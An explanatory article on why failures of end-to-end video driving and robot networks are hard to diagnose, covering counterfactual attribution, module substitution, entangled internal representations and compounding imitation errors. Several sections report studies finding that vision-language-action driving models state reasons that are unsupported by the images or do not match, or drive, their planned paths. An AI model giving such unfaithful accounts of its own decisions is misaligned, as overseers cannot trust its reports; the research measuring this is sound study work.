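# Why failures of end-to-end video systems are hard to diagnose, and what saliency maps and activations can show

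## What an end-to-end video system is and what it means to diagnose one

An end-to-end video system is a single neural network that takes in camera frames and puts out an action or a judgement, such as a steering angle, a movement of a robot's gripper or a button press in a video game. Engineers train the whole network to produce the final output, instead of building separate stages for finding objects, predicting their movements and choosing a response. The idea goes back to the late 1980s, when a small network called ALVINN steered a vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, defines such systems for driving as "fully differentiable programs" that turn raw sensor data into a plan or into control commands. Diagnosing a failure means finding out which part of the system, or of its training, was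 responsible, and that takes some background on how the network works.

### How video becomes an action

A frame reaches the network as an array of numbers, one per pixel for greyscale and three per pixel for colour. A single frame shows where things are but not how fast they are moving, so many systems feed in several frames at once. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which presented a network that learned video games from the screen, reduced each 210 × 160 colour frame to an 84 × 84 greyscale one and stacked the last four, giving an input of 84 × 84 × 4 numbers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the network can estimate velocity from the differences between the four frames. Other designs carry a memory from one frame to the next.

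The numbers then pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that sets negative values to zero:

$$a^{(l)} = \phi\left(W^{(l)} a^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right)$$

The input frames are $a^{(0)}$. After training, the weights $W^{(l)}$ and $b^{(l)}$ stay fixed. The activations $a^{(l)}$ are the numbers that layer $l$ produces for one input, so they change with every frame. In a convolutional layer, which is common for images, the same small grid of weights slides across the whole picture, so the layer responds to a pattern wherever it appears. Researchers call the complete function from observation to action the policy, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights.

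Training sets the network's weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's output is. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the output to compute the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if only that weight changed slightly. The training program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation requires every operation between pixels and action to have a usable derivative, which is what "differentiable" means in the definition above. The same backward calculation can continue past the first layer to the pixels themselves. Many saliency maps, the images that score each region of a frame by its estimated influence on the output, start from the resulting pixel gradients.

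Two kinds of training matter for video systems. In imitation learning the network learns to reproduce the recorded actions of an expert, usually a human driver or operator. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, minimises the average distance $\ell$ between the network's action and the expert's action $a$ over all recorded situations $s$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\, \ell\left(\pi_\theta(s), a\right)$$

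The recording shows what the expert did but not why, so a network that brakes when the expert braked may be responding to something else in the picture. Reinforcement learning doesn't use an expert. The network tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and training increases the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The network has to try bad actions too, and the survey by Chen and colleagues found that almost all work on reinforcement learning for driving had been done in simulators.

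### NVIDIA's steering network of 2016

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes the small system that revived the approach for cars. The team, at the chip maker NVIDIA, mounted three cameras behind a windscreen and recorded about 72 hours of human driving together with the steering. They expressed the steering command as $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius in metres, because $r$ becomes infinite on a straight road. They kept only video in which the driver was staying in a lane, sampled it at ten frames per second, and included extra frames from curves to stop the network from favouring straight ahead.

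The network, DAVE-2, has nine layers: a normalisation layer, five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, in which every input feeds every output. It has about 250,000 weights. It processes each frame separately, with no memory of earlier ones, and outputs a single number, the proposed $1/r$. Training minimised the squared difference between that number and the human driver's $1/r$.

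Good human driving is incomplete training data because it contains few examples of a car in the wrong place. The team therefore used images from side cameras, along with artificially shifted or rotated images, to show how the road would look from a bad position. They labelled each image with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. This was meant to guard against covariate shift, a difference between the inputs in training and those in use.

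Such a network can be tested open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop test runs it on recorded frames and compares its outputs with the recorded actions, so its outputs don't affect the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions determine what it sees next. NVIDIA's simulator ran closed-loop tests on recorded video by warping the next frame after each steering command to look as it would from the car's new position. Each time the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the team counted one six-second human intervention, so ten interventions in 600 seconds gave 90% autonomy. On a typical drive on roads in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

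Bojarski and colleagues designed the convolutional layers to extract features and the last three layers to act as a controller, but noted that with end-to-end training "it is not possible to make a clean break" between the two. They also displayed the activations of the first two layers. The outline of an unpaved road stood out clearly, while a picture of a forest produced mostly noise. The team took this as proof that the network had learned to detect useful road features from the steering signal alone. The activations establish that road outlines are present in the early layers, but they cannot establish whether the steering depended on them.

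### What the systems look like in 2026

Current driving networks usually plan a path several seconds long, and many do it by scoring candidates. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SparseDriveV2*, combine 1,024 path shapes with 256 speed profiles into some 262,000 possible trajectories $\tau$. The network gives each path and each speed profile a rough score, discards most of them, scores the surviving combinations more carefully and selects the best for the observation $o_t$:

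$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau}\, s(\tau, o_t)$$

*PlanWAM* (2026) generates 64 new candidates for each scene and predicts six scores for each candidate, including one for comfort. The other main family, vision-language-action models (VLAs), starts from a network already trained on images and text from the web. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) named the family in *RT-2*, where they trained such models, with up to 55 billion weights, to output robot movements as text tokens. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes in images from several cameras over several time steps, writes out a chain of reasoning and then produces a path of 64 points, all within 99 milliseconds. Its versions range from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and its training combines imitation with reinforcement learning.

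These newer systems give an engineer more to examine than a single steering value, but their written reasoning may not match their actions. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning improved the consistency between Alpamayo-R1's reasoning and its actions by 37%, so the two were evidently inconsistent often enough for an improvement of that size to be possible.

### Why engineers moved away from modular pipelines

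The older way to build a self-driving car is the modular pipeline, in which separate programs for perception, prediction and planning pass results to one another. Stanley, which won DARPA's 2005 race for driverless vehicles, had around thirty modules, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020). If such a car misbehaves, an engineer can go back through the logged outputs to find the first error, such as an object the detector missed.

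The interfaces between modules discard useful information. A perception module typically passes the planner a list of boxes around objects, and anything that does not fit in a box is lost. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a car hidden in the dark whose headlights reflect off other surfaces. A planner that receives only object positions has no access to the reflection, which a network that sees the whole image can learn to use. Rare objects also require extra work. To handle a ball rolling into the road, engineers must add balls to the detector's list and then write rules for what a ball means in a residential street and on a motorway.

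Engineers also tune a pipeline's detector for average accuracy over all objects, near and far, though the nearby moving ones matter most for safety. Errors accumulate along the pipeline, a weakness that *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) weighs against its easier debugging. End-to-end training adjusts the whole system to improve the driving itself, and performance tends to improve with more data. But *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a retrospective on DAVE-2's successor, says that high performance inevitably means losing "fine-grained explainability".

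Some end-to-end systems still have recognisable perception and planning parts, which are trained jointly and produce readable outputs, such as boxes around detected objects. But the parts also pass each other learned features, so a correct box does not guarantee that the planner received the right information.

### Diagnosis as a counterfactual claim

Saying that a part caused a failure means that replacing only that part would have prevented the failure. This is a claim about a run that never took place. The philosopher David Lewis expressed the underlying idea in 1973, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001): "We think of a cause as something that makes a difference".

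The definition is hard to meet because a recording shows only what happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) make this point about language-model agents in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. When an agent fails, a judge often reads the transcript and names the error. They argue that this label cannot separate a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. They want researchers to restore the state before the failure, change one thing and let the agent continue. The argument does not depend on the agent working with text, so it applies to video systems too.

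*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to agents that follow spoken-style directions through simulated buildings. These agents have separate outputs for perception, memory, planning and decision. When one of these outputs was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one, taken from an expert model with access to the full map or from an image-labelling model, and reran the rest of the episode. If the agent then succeeded, they counted the error as a cause, and if several errors qualified, they blamed the earliest. In a check of the method, these substitutions repaired between 81% and 97% of the failures, with memory errors the hardest to repair and decision errors the easiest. The method requires four outputs that someone can read and overwrite, whereas DAVE-2 has only one.

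Chance complicates the definition, since the same policy in nearly the same scene may fail on one run and succeed on the next. The natural amendment, which Lewis also made, is to ask how much the probability of failure would drop. Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, apply it to robot arms under bad viewing conditions. For a scene $s$ with a set of disturbances $c$, such as fog, blur or poor light, they define the contribution of disturbance $k$ as

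$$\Delta_k = r(c; s) - r(c^{\setminus k}; s)$$

where $r$ is the risk of failure and $c^{\setminus k}$ is the same set with $k$ removed. Under altered lighting one of their policies failed in 85% of episodes, and even so, they point out, a high average does not establish that better light would have saved a particular episode. Their own method estimates $\Delta_k$ with a trained model and without rerunning anything, so its answers are predictions about the counterfactual and not observations of it.

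Another difficulty is overdetermination, in which two causes are each sufficient. If fog and blur were both present and either alone would have made the robot fail, removing just one changes nothing, so neither counts as a cause under the simple definition. Sobolewski and colleagues found signs of something similar. For several pairs of disturbances, their model predicted that removing both would help more than the sum of the benefits from removing each alone. An engineer who changes one thing at a time can miss such a pair. What counts as a cause also depends on which parts the engineer lists. Halpern and Pearl, whose *Causes and Explanations* (2005) gives a formal definition of actual causes, accept that one event can cause another in one model of a situation but not in a closely related model.

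### Three places to look, and a car at dusk

The possible causes of a failure in an end-to-end video system fall into three groups. The first is perception, where the network's activations did not carry the right information about the scene. The second is the training data, which may have lacked the relevant situation or led the network to rely on a misleading cue. The third is the architecture and training procedure, including the image resolution, the length of the memory, the loss function and the random initial weights.

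NVIDIA's team traced two early failures to training data. Their first test robot followed a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. They suspected that the training images, which included sideways shifts, had never shown the robot pointing in the wrong direction. They added rotated images with suitable steering corrections, and the robot stayed on the path. This is close to a counterfactual test, although retraining produces a new network instead of changing a single part of the old one. Later, a demonstration car tuned during a rainy spell in Las Vegas drove worse when the sun came out, and left its lane after workers changed the fences and banners around the course. Retraining fixed the problem, but it added the new lighting and the new trackside objects together, so the team could not tell from the repair how much each had contributed.

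This hardly mattered for a demonstration. *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026), a study of two-handed robots, reports a similar result. One repair rule used the answer to a single coarse question to choose a correction and, if that failed, applied both available corrections. Within two attempts, it fixed as many failures as a rule that was given the true cause. Precise diagnosis is worth the effort when a second attempt is expensive or dangerous.

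Suppose, then, an invented car whose network takes the last four frames from a front camera and plans a path and speed for the next few seconds. It learned by imitation from human drivers. At dusk, on a street with a 50 km/h limit, a pedestrian in a dark coat steps off the kerb ahead. The planned speed stays constant, and the safety driver has to brake. In daylight the same car has slowed for pedestrians on the same street. An engineer with the recording would have to separate at least these explanations:

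| Possible explanation | Replacement that would have prevented the failure |
|---|---|
| The frames barely show the pedestrian against the dark background | A better-exposed image of the same scene |
| The frames show her, but the activations do not distinguish her from the background | Activations that carry her presence and position |
| The network registers a person but misjudges her movement | Activations with the correct movement |
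| The network registers her correctly, but the planned speed does not respond | A different mapping from the same activations to speed |
| The training recordings contain few pedestrians at dusk | Training with more of them |
| In the recordings, drivers at dusk mostly slowed behind other braking cars, and the network learned to respond to brake lights (a shortcut) | Recordings in which pedestrians appear without brake lights |
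| The network shrinks each frame until a distant person covers only a few pixels | A higher input resolution |
| The loss averages over all frames, and in most of them a steady speed is right | A loss that gives more weight to rare braking |
| Small errors in the preceding seconds had brought the car to a speed and position that no human driver recorded there | An earlier correction |
| The network did plan to slow down, and the separate speed controller failed to follow | A working controller |

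Several rows can apply to the same failure. For example, the activations may fail to pick out the pedestrian because there were too few dusk recordings. Either correcting the activations or having better data would then have prevented the failure, so both the activations and the shortage of recordings are causes under the definition. The engineer can fix only the shortage before the next drive.

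## Why perception errors and decision errors cannot be told apart from outside

If the car that failed to slow for the pedestrian at dusk had used a modular pipeline, an engineer could have tested its planner separately. *MoDitector* (2025), a method that searches for driving failures arising in one chosen module, writes the perception module's list of boxes as $\mathcal{B}_t = \{B_t^1, \ldots, B_t^{N_t}\}$, where $N_t$ is the number of objects detected at time $t$. The engineer can replace this list with correct boxes drawn by hand and rerun the planner. If the car now slows down, the missing or misplaced box was a cause of the failure. If it still doesn't slow down, the planner has a fault of its own.

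If $P$ is perception, $D$ is the decision stage and $x$ is the frames, the action is $D(P(x))$. The test compares this action with $D(z^*)$, where $z^*$ is the true description of the scene. It requires a point where the system can be split into $P$ and $D$, and an agreed meaning for the numbers passed between them, since $z^*$ cannot be defined without that meaning.

### Entangled faults in a captioning system

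Substitution can give unclear answers even when both conditions hold. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, applied it to a system that writes captions for photographs. A detector listed words for what was in the picture. A language model, which had no access to the picture, turned the words into 500 candidate captions, and a reranker chose the caption that matched the picture best. Crowdworkers corrected the output of one component, the researchers ran the rest of the system on the corrected version, and workers rated the captions that came out. On 1,000 images the results were as follows:

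| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. But part of the reranker's lead comes from its position. It makes the final choice, so a correction there goes straight to the output and can hide earlier mistakes. In the extreme case, overwriting a car's steering command can repair any steering failure, so the repair doesn't show that the last stage was faulty.

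Errors in single captions were harder to trace to one component than one would expect from the averages. One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector listed the word with a low score of 0.57, the language model built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker picked that sentence despite the low score. Nushi and colleagues concluded that they could not separate the three components' contributions to the error.

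In another case, a correction made the output worse. The detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After the researchers corrected the list, the language model gave a bear in glasses too low a probability and wrote about a person instead. A component can come to depend on the mistakes of the one before it, so a component may have been at fault even if correcting it doesn't repair the output. The researchers therefore corrected components in combination as well as singly. This is feasible with three components, which have eight combinations, but the number of combinations doubles with each added component.

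### Why a network has no true value to put in

Nushi and colleagues say that their method needs modules whose inputs and outputs are clearly defined and interpretable by people. An engineer can overwrite the activations at any layer of an end-to-end network, but nobody can write down the correct ones for a street at dusk, because they are often many thousands of numbers whose meaning emerged in training. The engineer could copy activations from a similar frame, but the same network produced them, so they may contain the same mistake.

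The network also has no defined layer where perception ends. A designer may intend the early layers for perception and the late ones for decisions, as NVIDIA's team did with DAVE-2. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) points out that a network's structure only suggests such roles. Training rewards the final output, so nothing forces a part of the network to learn its intended role, or only that role.

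### Two networks that brake at the same distance

Suppose two small networks each receive a picture of an obstacle $d$ metres away, compute one internal number, $z$, and decide whether to brake.

| Network | Internal number | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | $z = d + 10$ | brake if $z < 20$ |
| B | $z = d$ | brake if $z < 10$ |

Both networks brake when the obstacle is nearer than 10 metres and not otherwise. Suppose a safe car would brake for anything nearer than 20 metres, and an obstacle appears at 15 metres. Neither network brakes. In A, $z$ is 25 but the threshold of 20 is correct, so A seems to have misperceived the distance. In B, $z$ is correct but the threshold is ten metres too low, so B seems to have misjudged when to brake. Substituting the true distance for $z$ supports the same diagnoses. If the engineer replaces A's 25 with 15, A brakes. The substitution doesn't change what B does,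 because its $z$ is already 15.

Test driving cannot distinguish A from B, because they act identically on every possible input. Inspecting their internals helps less than one might expect, because the claim that A misperceives distance assumes that $z$ stands for the distance in metres, and nothing in the network establishes that. If $z$ stands for "distance plus ten", then A measures perfectly and its threshold corresponds to a true distance of only 10 metres, which is B's mistake. In a modular pipeline, the interface specification defines what $z$ means, but an end-to-end network has no such specification.

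The example is one case of a general fact. Let $T$ be any invertible re-encoding of the internal variables, such as adding ten, changing units or mixing several numbers together in a way that can be undone. Then

$$D(P(x)) = (D \circ T^{-1})\big((T \circ P)(x)\big)$$

so a network that applies $T$ after perception and undoes it before the decision behaves exactly like the original. Real networks permit many such changes. In a layer that sets negative values to zero, one can double all the weights leading into a neuron, along with its bias, and halve the weights leading out. The neuron's activation doubles whenever it isn't zero, and no output changes.

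One kind of perception failure remains under any re-encoding. If a street with a pedestrian and the same street without her produce identical activations at some layer, and everything later depends on that layer alone, then no decision stage can respond to her. An invertible $T$ cannot restore the lost difference. Whether the network lost the pedestrian is therefore independent of the encoding, while whether it placed her ten metres too far away depends on a convention. Even the loss cannot be detected from outside, because a network that keeps the difference but ignores it drives in the same way. Distinguishing these two cases requires looking inside the network, for instance with a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from the activations.

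An engineer may still have good grounds for preferring one account. If a network both brakes and steers as though every obstacle were ten metres further off, a single error in distance is a simpler explanation than two separate errors in its rules for braking and steering. But training does not necessarily produce the simplest solution, so the simpler explanation could still be wrong.

The distinction matters when someone replaces part of a network. If the engineer gives both networks a new vision stage that outputs the true distance, A now brakes at 20 metres, as it should, but B still brakes at 10. Retraining either network as a whole on correct braking would fix it even if nobody knew which kind of error it had.

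### What modules gain and lose

When a module's output has a known meaning, the system is also easier to test before anything fails. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) made this case for Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. Suppose a system must fail on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. A system that fails twice as often produces one failure in every $1/(2\varepsilon)$ inputs on average, so a test with far fewer examples cannot show whether the system is good enough. The number of test examples needed for an end-to-end system therefore grows as $1/\varepsilon$, and they expected training to need several orders of magnitude more.

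With modules, one can count the failures of each part and multiply. Let $M$ be the event that the detector misses a vehicle and $H$ the event that a vehicle is in a hazardous position. An accident of this type needs both:

$$\Pr(M \text{ and } H) = \Pr(H)\,\Pr(M \mid H)$$

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that a vehicle in a hazardous position is no harder to detect than an average one, since it is close to the camera. More generally, they allow each event to become at most $c$ times more likely once the others have happened. Then for $T$ events

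$$\Pr(\text{all } T \text{ occur}) \le c^T \prod_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(\text{event } t)$$

With three events of probability $10^{-6}$ each and $c = 1.1$, the bound is about $1.3 \times 10^{-18}$. By their formula, about 16 million examples in which none of the three events occurred would support that bound with 95% confidence. Testing the whole system directly to the same standard would take on the order of $10^{18}$ examples.

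The argument depends on $c$, which can be large at dusk. A detector might miss one pedestrian in a million overall but one in a hundred of those who wear dark clothes at dusk and are directly in front of the car. That makes $c$ equal to 10,000, and if all three events have that value, the bound rises to $10^{-6}$, no better than a single component. The argument also leaves out failures that happen while every module works properly, because it assumes they are very rare.

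The usual reply is that modules compound each other's errors, an objection that *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) repeats along with information bottlenecks and conflicting objectives. This is compatible with the argument that small failure probabilities multiply into tiny ones, because the two describe different arrangements. Probabilities multiply when an accident requires several things to go wrong together, but they roughly add when a planner relies on a detector and either can spoil the result. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's own bound for the complete system contains a sum over its sub-modules. The conflict between objectives is harder to answer because, as Chen and colleagues note, planning aims at safety and comfort, which a detector with better average accuracy does not necessarily improve.

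Glasmachers criticized end-to-end training on different grounds, by showing that it can break down. He built a module of 94 weights that only had to copy its input, one of ten symbols, through a bottleneck of four neurons. One module learned this easily. When he stacked modules and trained them together, each added module multiplied the training effort by about ten, and with five modules, eight of ten runs had not succeeded after a billion gradient computations. When he stacked two modules on a network that read handwritten digits, only three of ten runs learned to classify all ten digits, and with four modules, no run learned anything.

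The breakdown isn't general, because these bottlenecks are an unusually hard case and engineers have since trained driving networks with billions of weights. But they rarely train such networks from random weights in a single stage. NVIDIA, for example, built *Alpamayo-R1* in stages on a pretrained vision-language model. The observation about unassigned roles holds however well training goes.

Few current systems are a single undivided block, and the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that what matters is whether their learned structure supports safe planning. A network that produces readable intermediate outputs might therefore provide the diagnostic benefit of modules without being divided into them.

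### Detected objects as extra outputs

UniAD, a 2023 driving network, has perception and prediction parts that each produce readable results. According to the 2024 review *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia*, these parts exchange queries, which are learned lists of numbers, and a planner combines information from the queries to predict the car's path.

After a failure, an engineer can therefore inspect the objects UniAD detected. But the planner works from the queries, and the readable results are decoded from them, so correcting a detected box doesn't change the plan. Repeating the substitution test would require the query the network would have produced if it had perceived the scene correctly, which is the same missing $z^*$.

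The separation is complete in *PARA-Drive*, by Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024). Perception, prediction and planning branch off from one shared set of features that represents the surroundings from above. Weng and colleagues train the branches together, but no branch depends on another's output. They can switch some branches off while driving, which makes the system nearly three times as fast. The planner can't be using the detected objects, since it works without them. *DriveTransformer* (2025), which presents a rival network, describes removing the connections between branches as a way to make training more stable, and objects that Weng and colleagues tested their design only in open loop.

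The extra outputs still provide some information about a failure. Training the perception branch shapes the features it shares with the planner, and a correct box around the pedestrian shows that those features contained her position in some form. If the planned speed stayed constant anyway, the failure probably arose between the shared features and the plan. A missing box is less informative, because the features may have lacked the pedestrian, or they may have contained what the planner needed while the perception branch failed to extract her.

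### Stated reasons

Some vision-language-action models write out a reason before they produce a path, for example "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red." The paper on *Alpamayo-R1* lists human-readable rationales and safety cross-checks during driving among the benefits. In that model the reasoning depends on the camera images and the car's recent motion, and the path depends on all of these and the reasoning:

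$$c \sim p(c \mid x), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid c, x)$$

Here $x$ stands for the images and other inputs, $c$ for the text and $a$ for the path. Because $x$ also appears in the second expression, the images can influence the path without going through the text. The connection between text and path is even weaker in some other designs. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes networks that produce both from the same visual features, without the path explicitly depending on the text.

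*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) checked whether reason and path agree in Alpamayo 1.5, a successor with 10 billion weights, using 150 pairs from simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. Annotators first judged each reason without seeing the path, using only the video, and found 50 unreliable. Of these, 43 made claims that the images did not support, such as that a vehicle was ahead when it was in the next lane. Reasons for keeping in lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but reasons for changing lane were reliable in only 16 of 42.

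For 26 of the 100 reliable reasons, the path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. These mismatches were a useful warning sign, since 27% of the mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 3% of the matching ones. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so the figures don't give the rates on ordinary roads. One annotator also labelled most of the pairs alone.

Agreement between text and path does not show that the path depends on the text. To test dependence, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, changed the text and kept the images fixed. They rewrote the stated decision, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", or deleted the text altogether, and measured how far the path moved. From this they subtracted the movement caused by a mere paraphrase, because a network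 may react to any change in wording. They compared each effect with what happened when they blanked out the cameras. They also counted how often the unedited text and path agreed on left or right. On one set of 349 real driving events, their results for three models work out as follows, with the effects given as a share of the camera-blanking effect:

| Model | Path on the stated side | Effect of rewriting the decision | Effect of deleting the text |
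|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 10% | 26% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 15% | 7% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 19% | under 1% |

AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, but changing what the text said moved the path less than removing the text did, and other content changes had even smaller effects. Much of the agreement may arise because the text and the path both depend on the same images and driving instruction. In Alpamayo-1.5, a rewritten decision moved the path more, but deleting the text had hardly any effect beyond that of a paraphrase. The text can therefore influence the path in Alpamayo-1.5, but an engineer who only deleted it would conclude that it did nothing, because the network can evidently reach much the same path without it.

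A fourth model, ORION, reacted no more to a rewritten decision than to a paraphrase. Yu and colleagues report that in another test, VLADriveBench, the reasoning also shaped the actions of Alpamayo 1.5 but not those of ORION.

The 19% share may be a larger response than it sounds, because blanking the cameras removes everything the network sees, while even a path that followed the text perfectly might move only a metre or so when "left" becomes "right". The left-right counts may also make the Alpamayo models look worse than they are. Manalu and colleagues recorded the side on which the path ended, and on a road that bends right, a path nudged slightly to the left can still end on the right. Yu and colleagues measured paths against the lane for this reason, and their annotators found 74% agreement for the same model, though on different scenes and only for reasons they had judged reliable.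 The version of Alpamayo-R1 in the table had not gone through the reinforcement learning that NVIDIA credits with improving consistency, so its figures don't test that claim.

Manalu and colleagues also edited the images. They erased the object named in a model's stated reason, along with its shadows and reflections, and ran the model again. The new text never cited the missing object, so the reasons did respond to the scene, but the path did not always change with them. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first gave a stopped truck as a reason to nudge right. With the truck erased, it gave another vehicle as a reason to nudge left, but the path stayed approximately the same.

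Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that is faithful, meaning it reflects how the network arrived at the action. For 200 samples, an annotator compared the reasons Alpamayo gave before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved where the reasons had stayed the same or become worse. The researchers then trained a second model to score whether the scene, reasons and path fit together, and used the scores as a reward. The resulting planner responded 1.6 times as strongly to artificial images of rare situations as a leading planner did.

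They also prove that such consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A network can produce a reason that fits the scene and a path that fits the reason, yet compute the path without using the text. This is the problem of networks A and B again, with a sentence in place of $z$. Their strictest definition of faithfulness rules this out by requiring the action to depend on the scene only through the text. Such a system would be a modular pipeline with English as its interface, and the planner would not receive anything the text left out, such as the exact position of the kerb.

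### Naming an obstacle and avoiding it

Counting how often a model recognises an obstacle and how often it then acts correctly leaves out these complications. *VLAN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports such counts for seven general-purpose vision-language models. Its benchmark tests whether models can plan routes that suit different users, including wheelchair users, walking robots and drones, in 1,000 scenes reconstructed from video. For each route, the study recorded whether the model's text named the right kind of obstacle and whether its planned movements reached the goal without a collision.

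| Model | Misnamed, failed | Misnamed, succeeded | Named, failed | Named, succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 63.4% | 8.5% | 23.3% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.1% | 39.7% | 12.8% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.4% | 33.2% | 16.4% | 28.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 23.6% | 37.6% | 12.3% | 26.5% |
| Idefics3-8B | 34.2% | 40.4% | 10.4% | 14.9% |
| Molmo2-8B | 61.4% | 24.1% | 9.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 58.7% | 20.1% | 16.7% | 4.5% |

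Naming the obstacle correctly made little difference to success. Idefics3 succeeded on 59% of the routes where it named the obstacle correctly and on 54% of those where it didn't. Across the seven models, the success rate with correct naming ranged from seven percentage points higher than without it to four points lower. One reason may be the choice of task. The success rates appear to be for the drone, since they match those Hu and colleagues give for it. On 71% of the drone's test routes, the obstacle was not in its way at the height it flew, so a wrong name could do no harm. The scores also come from a single run of each model, without error bars.

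The text of the paper describes the four columns of the original table as "operational outcome categories" that do not fully separate the causes of failure, although the table's caption calls the "named, failed" column "pure planning failure". A model that names the obstacle wrongly may fail for an unrelated reason, and one that names it correctly may still fail because it misjudges where things are or what the particular user needs. For example, a model can output the right word for a barrier but misplace it by a metre. Most engineers would call that a perception error, but the table would count the resulting failure as a planning failure.

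## How small errors build up before a failure is visible

A driving network acts many times a second, and each action changes the next frame. If the car steers slightly too far left, the next frame shows the road from slightly too far left. Human drivers seldom put a car there, so the training recordings contain few such frames and the network is more likely to make another mistake. That mistake takes the car to a position even rarer in the recordings. The network's own actions thus cause covariate shift, which can also have outside causes such as a change in the weather. NVIDIA used shifted and rotated training images to try to supply some of the missing frames.

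*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes how this can happen with braking. A human driver who is braking in one frame is almost always still braking in the next, so a network that receives its previous action as an input can predict the human's current action very well by repeating the last one. On the road, that input is the network's own last action rather than the human's recorded one, so if the network brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking. Removing the input doesn't necessarily help, because a stack of frames also shows whether the car is slowing down. Some researchers call this pattern causal confusion, though Spencer and colleagues dispute the label.

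### What a small error rate can cost

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give limits on the damage. Suppose a run lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of the learner's policy and $J(\pi^*)$ that of the expert's. On the states that the expert visits, the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps on average. Then

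$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

In outline, the bound holds because the learner acts exactly as the expert would until their first disagreement, so until then it visits only the expert's states. On those states, it has a chance $\varepsilon_t$ of disagreeing at step $t$, and these chances add up to $T\varepsilon$ over the run. After the first disagreement, the learner may reach any state, and the theorem assumes nothing about how it behaves there. Every remaining step may then incur the maximum cost, for a total of at most $T$. Since the chance of any disagreement is at most $T\varepsilon$, the expected extra cost is at most $T^2\varepsilon$.

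At ten frames per second, a minute of driving has 600 steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the learner would average 0.6 mistakes per minute on the human recordings, while the bound allows 360. To reach this worst case, the learner would need a 60% chance of going wrong at the first step and then stay wrong for the whole minute. Ross and colleagues also cite a milder example, a predictor that receives its own previous output as input. One mistake makes the following outputs wrong until a second mistake undoes the first. For the same $T$ and $\varepsilon$, their formula gives about 126 mistakes.

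The second bound uses an error rate measured on the states that the learner itself reaches. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

To prove this, Ross and colleagues consider runs in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes. Giving the learner one more step changes the cost only if the learner disagrees with the expert at that step, and then adds at most $u$. Going from no learner steps to $T$ therefore adds at most $uT\varepsilon$. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, $u$ is 1 and the bound is 0.6 for the minute of driving. If a single mistake can put the car where even the expert can't rescue it, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the second bound is no better than the first.

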